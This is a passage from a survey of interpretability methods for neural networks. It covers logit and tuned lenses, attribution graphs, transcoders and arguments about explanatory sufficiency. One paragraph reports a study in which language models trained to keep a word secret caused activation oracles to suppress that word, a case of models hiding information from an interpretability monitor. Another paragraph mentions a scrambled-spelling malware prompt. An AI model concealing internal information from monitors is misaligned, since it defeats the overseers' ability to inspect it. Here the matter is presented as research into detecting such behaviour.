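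Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to running the model with the outputs of all later layers set to zero. It adds up the same terms as direct logit attribution but stops partway and uses the scale of the partial total, so the two methods can disagree. If the model adds A, B and C in that order, the lens gives a logit of 9.3 after A, 9.6 after B and 8 after C. C appears to lower the logit by 1.6, but its direct contribution is +1.

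The lens also leaves out what the later layers do. Oskin classifies it as a projection, a choice of how to look at a hidden state. If "million" is the top token after layer 30, the lens shows that the hidden state already favors "million" in the form that the output head uses. It doesn't show which input words caused this, or why the final layers changed the result. The post itself says that the lens reveals only some of what is going on.

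The method works only if intermediate layers represent tokens in roughly the same way as the last layer. According to nostalgebraist, one could build a model that makes the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotates the hidden state at every layer. The lens would produce nonsense on that model, even though no information would be missing. Training probably discourages such rotations. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so it can easily leave parts of that vector unchanged, and the usual penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones.

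The logit lens works poorly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens is also biased. On average over many texts, it gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. This bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

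### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which adjusts the hidden state h before passing it to the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A × h + b)

The vector b adds the average contribution of later layers, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A converts the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses. Each layer has its own A and b, which are trained to match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible while the model itself stays fixed. The training target is the model's own predictions rather than the actual next words, so training does not reward the lens for predicting text better than the model does.

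The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better. To test whether it depends on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that affect the lens most, then erased each one inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

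They also tested whether the two outputs change in the same way, for instance whether both become more likely to predict "dog". In Pythia 160M, the agreement was weaker in earlier layers, where more computation remains, but the tuned lens did somewhat better than the logit lens at every layer. These are proper tests of faithfulness, and the tuned lens does fairly well on them.

The tuned lens is still a simple stand-in for the later layers. If it gives the right answer at layer 10, a linear map can predict the answer from that layer's hidden state. The model itself may need several more layers to compute the answer, and the lens does not show how those layers do so.

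The Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with averaged derivatives, has the same limit. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses it to find words that a hidden state makes more likely now or later in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The results are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, on LessWrong, calls the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. The discussion there distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding the algorithm that computes them, and treats the Jacobian lens as a way of finding variables.

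### Finding where an answer becomes readable

Despite these limits, the logit lens is useful for choosing which parts of the model to investigate. It needs only one run of the model and one extra multiplication per layer, and researchers can follow it up with interventions.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used it this way in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained language models to keep a word such as "leaf" secret, then trained a second model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about the first model's hidden states. In one setting, an oracle trained on an unmodified model named the secret word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on models hiding the same word named it 35% of the time.

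A simple classifier could still detect the word inside these oracles, so the information had not disappeared. The logit lens showed that they were suppressing it on the way to the output, and suggested where. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this by undoing the effects of training in different ranges of layers, which traced the problem to the middle and late layers.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests whether the logit lens can predict the results of steering interventions. To steer a model toward an answer such as "Paris", one subtracts the average hidden state on other prompts from the average on prompts with that answer, then adds the difference to the hidden state on a new prompt. People usually choose the layer to steer by trial and error or use the middle one. Billa instead measures how often the logit lens gives the correct answer at each layer.

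Across 24 pairs of concepts, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The lens also helped choose the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering toward "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect. A trained classifier would not have revealed this difference, because it could detect the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

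Depth explains some of the correlation between lens accuracy and steering. Both improve toward the end of a model, and in Gemma-2-2B the correlation across layers fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth (the first is a rank correlation and the second an ordinary one, so they are not strictly comparable). The many concepts with almost no lens accuracy and almost no steering effect can also raise the correlation across concepts. Without them, it was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or more in three other models.

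The tuned lens was less useful for choosing which layer to steer. The table shows the effect of steering Gemma-2-2B at the layer where each lens was most accurate, as a percentage of the effect at the best layer.

| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Changing words (such as opposites) | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

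Billa explains that the steering vector reaches the output head through the residual stream, without the translation that the tuned lens applies. This kind of steering therefore needs the concept to already be in the form that the output head uses, and the logit lens tests for this. The tuned lens is better for finding when information first appears.

This explanation also suggests when the prediction should fail. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens had an accuracy of 27%, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The steering vector favored more than 13,000 other tokens over "odd". For gender, the vector favored the right token, "she", but "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, and steering added only 0.012.

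## Attribution graphs: linear accounting through all layers with attention held fixed

Direct logit attribution shows how much each part of a model added to a logit, but not what led that part to add it. To find out, researchers can divide the logit among features inside the model, then divide each feature's activation among earlier features, and so on back to the prompt's tokens. The result is an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the current version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and used it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

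### Transcoders in place of feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers make this accounting difficult because they are nonlinear and their neurons often respond to many unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaced these layers with transcoders. A transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from the same input, but it has many more neurons, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers call a transcoder's neurons features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Texas.

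For each token, a feature does the following:

1. It multiplies the hidden state by its input vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results.
2. If the total is below a threshold, the feature stays off. Otherwise the total is its activation.
3. It multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the layer's output.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the hidden state at one layer but has output vectors for that layer and every later one. One feature can then replace a chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

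Training rewards accurate outputs and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its outputs had an error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, partly because small errors build up from layer to layer. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

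### Making the sums exact for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the true output of the feed-forward layer. They add this difference, the error term, back in as a constant.
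3. They hold the attention weights at their recorded values.
4. They do the same with the normalization scales, as in direct logit attribution.

The corrected replacement has exactly the same hidden states and logits as the original on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is therefore

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

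where the weight depends on both features' vectors and on the frozen attention weights and scales between them.

Here is a much simplified graph, with made-up numbers, for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

| Target | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | "Dallas" 1.5, error 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say Austin" feature | "Texas" 3.0, "say a capital" 2.0, error 1.0 | 6.0 |
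| Logit for "Austin" | "say Austin" 3.0, "Texas" 1.0, "Dallas" 0.5, error 0.5 | 5.0 |

The last row gives "Dallas" a direct contribution of 0.5. To find its full effect, suppose every feature has a threshold of 1 and we switch "Dallas" off. The input to "Texas" falls to 0.5, so "Texas" switches off too. "Say Austin" falls from 6.0 to 3.0 and now contributes only 1.5 to the logit. The logit drops to 2.0, a loss of 3.0, six times the direct contribution of "Dallas".

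This is the main advantage over a sum at the last layer. But the calculation holds the error terms, attention weights and scales at their recorded values, whereas removing "Dallas" in the original model could change all of them. The sums are exact for this prompt with those values frozen, but this doesn't guarantee that they exactly predict what the original model would do after an intervention.

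### Error terms as leftovers

Like Steerling's leftover term, the error terms keep the sums exact, and would do so even if the features were useless. Steerling has one leftover term per position, just before the output head, while an attribution graph has an error term for every feed-forward layer at every position. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

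Ameisen and colleagues measure how much influence comes from error terms by tracing influence backward from the output. At each feature, they divide the influence among the incoming edges in proportion to their size, ignoring signs. Every path ends at a prompt token or an error term. In a graph they present as representative, for completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence came from the prompt and 39% from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% came from the prompt.

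A more lenient score measures the share of direct input to the important nodes that does not come from error terms. For the same graph it was 80%. The two scores differ because losses accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the influence goes to error terms at each step, 64% is left after two steps.

Attribution graphs work much worse on some prompts. One prompt, written in scrambled spelling, asked Haiku for malware, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

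### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) used the real graph for the Dallas prompt to ask whether Haiku works out the state and then its capital, or has instead memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labeled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

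Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested it with interventions on Haiku itself:

- Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas".
- Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.
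- Inhibiting "Texas" and activating the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

The last result is the most persuasive because the researchers inserted features for California, not Sacramento, and the model still answered "Sacramento." It is hard to see how a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could produce that answer. The experiment does not show how much that link contributes to the model's normal answer.

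Some of the other results are less informative than they look. The interventions hold the outputs of the feed-forward layers fixed up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights frozen, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call such agreement trivial and give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero often changed too little. Such values may not occur in normal use, so these tests may not meet the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues.

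Other groups have since rebuilt the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar two-step paths for state capitals in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### How well graphs predict the original model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing every feature in the graph in turn and measuring how much each later feature changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. So a graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, although they froze attention in this test too.

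The corrected replacement is less reliable for predicting the size of an effect several layers later. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the resulting differences in the hidden state. One layer later, the differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement weakened with each further layer, and the sizes of the differences could diverge drastically. They suspect this is because the replacement freezes the normalization scales, which would adjust to the change in the original model.

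This may explain why experiments like the Dallas one succeed, since they mostly test whether a feature or token becomes more or less likely. Predicting a specific change, such as a 3.0 drop in the logit, would require much better agreement.

### Why the model attended to a token

Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words, because they hold the attention weights fixed. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

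Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by dividing up the attention scores as well. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so if each hidden state is a sum of features, one can multiply it out:

score = sum over pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight for the pair) + terms with constants and errors

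This too is an exact sum. For the heads that copied "Sally", the largest terms showed that the heads favored names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier moved the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the "Sally" position.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

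The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism that Haiku used when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the color matched, and others when it did not. Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's color and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

Three problems remain. First, the sum explains a single score, but softmax turns scores into attention weights by comparing them across positions. If "Sally" scores 3 and the only other word scores 1, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other word also scores 3, "Sally" gets 50%, even though no term in its own score has changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

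Second, the features in each pair need explaining. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the relevant heads attended to the option "1945" because of "correct answer" features on it. Error terms obscured much of the computation that had identified 1945 as correct.

Third, the new graphs use a different kind of feature, which a sparse autoencoder extracts from the hidden state at each layer. This makes it practical to tell which heads carry each edge, but attribution through the feed-forward layers is no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that the results may therefore be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

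Work on attention continued in 2026. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses pairs of features to explain a head that matches rhymes, such as "gleam" with "dream". The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added interpretable attention nodes to graphs that also contain transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users create such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for interpretable components directly in the joint query-key space.

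### Transcoders that skip steps

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer checks each pair separately, and its second layer combines the two results.

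In a LessWrong post of the same name, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs but used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two, even though all its error terms would be zero. An ordinary transcoder found both steps.

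The researchers attribute the skipped intermediate steps to the training penalty on active features. This penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur four times the penalty. Training can therefore favor early features that skip the intermediate steps.

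They found signs of the same problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but ordinary transcoders showed no such imbalance. The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph built with ordinary transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The graph built with the cross-layer transcoder made the model seem to have simply memorized the text.

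Suppressing the verb-list features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model cannot have memorized. This favors the first account, but the researchers concede that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the second account could be right. Ordinary transcoders are not always faithful either. Another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a network that computes absolute values to construct cases in which the transcoder's mechanism differs from the model's.

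One reader of the LessWrong post objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods can differ even when their outputs match. Lyu and colleagues make a similar argument using sorting algorithms. The missing step also matters in practice, because someone who relied on the one-step graph would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer if the second layer stopped reading the first layer's results.

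### Dividing up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the original model's weights instead of using a replacement model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. The method treats attention matrices the same way, and their subcomponents usually span several heads.

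The subcomponents were trained so that only a few matter for any given token, and removing any combination of the others changes the output little. In a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and each token needed 205 on average. Without the remainder, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the needed subcomponents, it predicted text as well as the original had after about 12% of its training.

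The supposedly unneeded subcomponents can also matter in combination. Removing the most damaging ones found in a short search changed the output moderately, while removing those found in a search 16 times as long changed it drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but they want theirs to be more robust. They also caution that explaining an attribution graph, even one built from their own subcomponents, is not the same as explaining the model's computation.

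### The work of reading a graph

Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the more lenient score by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then label the features and sort them into groups such as "Texas", and the resulting simple diagrams leave out most of the pruned graph.

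The labels can be wrong. The researchers could check arithmetic features on every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found they had mislabeled several. For example, they had thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. Similar mistakes would be harder to catch in features for refusals.

The transcoder also has to be trained, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

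Automation could reduce the manual work. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic way of grouping features that suited all their cases. *ADAG* groups features by which inputs affect them and which outputs they affect, then uses a language model to describe each group. Its main test case is again state capitals.

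## Arguments over whether explaining one step is enough

Researchers who build attribution graphs trace outputs back through a whole model because they think a sum at the last layer leaves too much unexplained. Others think the sum explains the output, because once you know the concept activations, knowing the rest of the input adds nothing. Another view is that the sum only replaces the question of why the model produced this output with the question of why it had these activations. Still others think there is no general answer, because the sum can be enough for one question and useless for another.

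### Screening off

Suppose that two photos, one of a cherry and one of a red balloon, both give 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "round". The cherry head gives both a logit of 1.1, because it receives nothing except those two numbers. Philosophers say that the concepts screen off the input from the output. Once you know the activations, learning more about the photo tells you nothing more about the logit:

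P(output | concepts, input) = P(output | concepts)

Koh and colleagues appeal to this when they offer a bottleneck's concepts as explanations. Rudin (2018) defends a more general version in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes."

Rudin mainly criticizes explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. The second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it's wrong in 10% of cases, users can't tell which explanations to trust. Even a second model that imitates the first very well may use different features. For example, suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race, so a second model might imitate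 it well using race. The explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then misdescribe the first model.

A readable last step avoids this problem because it is part of the model. The argument is strongest when every step is readable. Rudin's example is a short list of rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can follow the whole computation from a person's record to the prediction. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

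Rudin makes the same claim for an image classifier built on a deep network. The classifier's last part, the prototype layer, stores pieces of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay. The network finds the parts of a new photo that are most similar to its prototypes and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin calls these explanations "the actual computations of the model".

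That is true of the weighted sum, but the deep network also learns how to measure similarity. It might match a throat to a prototype because of the markings or because of the lighting, and the sum would be the same. Rudin criticizes saliency maps for a similar gap. They show which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them, and in one example the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same. With prototypes, we know how the network combines the similarities but not what produced them. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and the prototype network seems to be far from the transparent end.

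Screening off also can't be enough for an explanation, because every complete layer of a network screens off the input from the output, whether or not anyone can understand that layer. The logits do this too, since the concepts make no further difference to the probabilities once the logits are fixed. If screening off were enough, "the model chose 'cherry' because 'cherry' had the highest logit" would be a complete explanation, and the concepts would add nothing to it. Anyone who thinks the concepts explain more than the logits must have another reason, presumably that the concepts mean something to people.

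The output may also depend on the input in ways the named concepts don't capture. In Steerling-8B, the unknown concepts and the leftover term also reach the head, so two texts with identical known activations can get different logits. In a bottleneck with leakage, the output depends on the input only through the concept activations, but these carry more information than the facts they are named after, so two birds with black wings can still get different scores.

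### The argument from ordinary linear heads

A simple argument for the relocation view starts with the image classifier that Wong and colleagues studied. Its usual head computes every class score as an exact sum over 2,048 features, but nobody thinks this sum explains the classifier. A concept bottleneck does the same kind of arithmetic, so the arithmetic can't be what makes its sum an explanation. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) makes a similar point about science. For any phenomenon, an enormous range of models represent a system as organized parts that change according to some principles, but only a handful of those models explain the phenomenon.

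A concept bottleneck gives names to a model's intermediate values. These names matter for what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation of each input, parameter and calculation. But Raman and colleagues argue that whether a name is right depends on what causes the prediction. If a model predicts "red fruit" from the fruit bowl rather than the fruit, they say, interpreting the concept prediction is "vacuous". Their experiments with masked image regions suggest that real models have this problem.

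A defender of sufficiency can accept that the units in the sum need a meaning and still deny that anyone has to explain the backbone. The dispute then turns on what it takes for an activation to mean "red fruit". There are at least two standards:

- The activation is high for photos with red fruit and low for other photos, in data like the training data.
- The activation changes when the fruit's color changes and stays the same when other things change.

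If red fruit in the training photos always appears in bowls, and the bowls never hold anything else, backbone B from the cherry example meets the first standard but fails the second, because it responds to the bowl. Ordinary accuracy tests check only the first standard.

The second standard is the right one for predicting the model's behavior on new photos, so the relocation view is correct that causes matter. But checking whether an explanation meets it takes only changed photos and a record of the activations. The check requires knowing what the backbone responds to, which is much easier to find out than how its layers compute the response.

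A contribution can be hard to interpret even when its input is correctly named. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The inputs are ordinary facts about patients, so the difficulty does not come from a backbone.

Lipton also describes a stricter notion, simulatability, which requires that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. The cherry head is easily simulatable, but the whole cherry classifier is not, because nobody could run the backbone by hand. A large head may not be simulatable either, as Lipton notes that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than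 a compact neural network.

### Explanatory depth

The philosophers of science Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) offer a way to treat the issue as a matter of degree. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* is about what makes one explanation deeper than another. In their account, an explanation gives the values of some variables and a generalization that links them to the outcome. The generalization must also show how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed those variables.

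Their example is a formula for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + unknown error

A rule relating a plant's height to the water and fertilizer it receives explains the height to some extent if it correctly gives the effect of moderate changes in them. This holds even though the rule is not a law of nature and fails if someone pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would explain the height more deeply, because it would answer more of what Hitchcock and Woodward call "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

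On this account the cherry sum is an explanation, and the strong form of the relocation view, that it explains nothing, is wrong. The sum gives two values, 0.9 and 0.8, and a formula that yields 1.1. The formula is more robust than the plant formula because it holds for any values of "red" and "round", however they came about. Even the sum over 2,048 unnamed features explains a little, since it can be used to predict the effect of deleting one.

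The account also distinguishes between exact sums that look alike. Hitchcock and Woodward consider an altered version of Galileo's law of falling bodies that is right for a few chosen heights and wrong for all the heights between them. They say it explains nothing, and suggest requiring a formula to hold throughout some range around the actual values. The linear map that Golden computes for a language model generally fails this test, because its gates are frozen at values that are right for only one text.

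According to Hitchcock and Woodward, perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to include a variable that the simpler one left out. Galileo's law does not mention the planet's mass, so it fails on Mars. Newton's laws include the mass and work there too. For the cherry classifier with backbone B, the missing variable is the bowl. With "round" fixed at 0.8, a fuller account would be

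logit = 1.1 with a bowl, −0.5 without one

The comparison is imperfect because Galileo's law fails when the planet changes, whereas the head's formula still holds when someone removes the bowl, since the bowl acts only through "red". But Hitchcock and Woodward prefer Newton because they think an explanation should show what the outcome depends on, and that reason applies here too, because the logit depends on the bowl.

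By this measure alone, the deepest explanation of the classifier would be the whole network, which gives the right logit for every possible photo but which a person could use only by running it. Range therefore has to be balanced against readability, and a rough statement such as "'red' responds mainly to bowls" may be worth more than an exact one. Hitchcock and Woodward accept a similar trade-off, allowing that a deep theory of plant growth might predict heights less accurately than the simple formula. *Explanatory Depth* (2022) goes further and argues that explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. If that is right, an explanation can leave out low-level detail without becoming shallow.

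### The impossibility theorem

One might try to explain the activations with another exact sum, by dividing each activation among the pixels. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what anyone can learn this way. It covers complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem concerns a test with two possible answers. For instance, a user who sees only the attribution has to decide whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. Success is measured by the probability of answering correctly when the first answer is true and the probability when the second is true, each for the least favorable model. According to the theorem, these two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The user could reach 1 without the attribution, by flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always giving the same answer (1 + 0).

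The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The question concerns a range of values around the feature's current value, and some of the baseline lies outside that range. With an all-black image as the baseline, this is true for most photos.
2. The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behavior of interest inside the range with simple bent lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks can do this.

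In a small example, a single input has a current value of 5 and a baseline of 0, and the user wants to know what happens between 4 and 6. Because there is only one input, a complete method must give it an attribution equal to the output at 5 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
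| Falling | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rising, higher start | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but raising the input has a different effect in each. The last model matches the first between 4 and 6, but its attribution is zero. The attribution compares the output at 5 with the output at a distant point, so it gives no information about the slope at 5. Linearity extends the example to models with many inputs, because a feature that acts alone must get the same attribution as it does here.

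The last row illustrates a mistake people make in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero attributions to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the predicted survival benefit, but near-zero attributions don't establish this.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases, because a worst-case theorem might matter little if bad cases were rare. For a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the current input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

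The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a straight line with an attribution of 2 between 0 and 5 must rise by 0.4 per unit everywhere. It can still apply to additive models, since all four models in the table are generalized additive models with one input, and a reader needs their plots to tell them apart. The theorem also does not apply to the slope, because the slope is not a complete attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope reliably detects sensitivity to very small changes.

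Running the model on changed inputs always works in principle, but it can take many runs. Suppose we want to test whether a watermark of ten pixels matters, and we know a limit on how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

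Two other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that dividing credit among single features fails even for extremely simple functions when the features are correlated, and shows that giving credit to groups of features can work. Equally accurate models can also rank correlated features in opposite orders of importance, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. Concurvity causes the same problem in additive models.

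### Does the relocation argument prove too much?

If a sum explains nothing until someone has explained its inputs, then whatever explains those inputs needs explaining too, and so on forever. By that standard, no scientist or doctor has ever explained anything. Lipton points out that humans have none of the kinds of transparency that people ask of models, and that we may use different processes to make decisions and to explain them.

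Scientific explanations stop somewhere, and where they stop matters. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as parts and activities that produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Describing the mechanism does not explain why the starting condition occurred, and it does not require going down to the level of physics. Their description of how DNA copies itself stops at the shapes and weak charges of the molecules that pair up.

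However, a complete description has to run from start to finish "without gaps". One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals to the next. The first cell releases molecules that cross the space between the cells and bind to receptors, which changes the second cell's voltage. Someone who began with molecules already on the receptors could explain the change in voltage, but not how the first cell signaled to the second.

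Likewise, the cherry sum fully explains how the activations produce the logit. An explanation of why this photo got this logit has to start from the photo, so it also needs the path from the photo to the activations, which the sum leaves out. Proponents of the relocation view can therefore ask for that path without demanding an endless series of further explanations, because the photo is the starting condition and nobody has to explain why it contains a bowl.

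Similarly, we accept a person's stated reason for a decision without asking what produced it, unless we have cause for doubt. When a doctor says "I heard crackling in the lungs", we don't ask how the doctor's brain recognized the sound, because another doctor can listen to the same lungs and doctors have long experience of how reliable such reports are. Admissions decisions have given more cause for doubt. Lipton mentions reports by journalists and social scientists that decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often concealed racial or gender discrimination. If a college added each applicant's leadership score to their grades, the total would be an exact sum of named contributions, but any discrimination would be in how the committee arrived at the leadership score.

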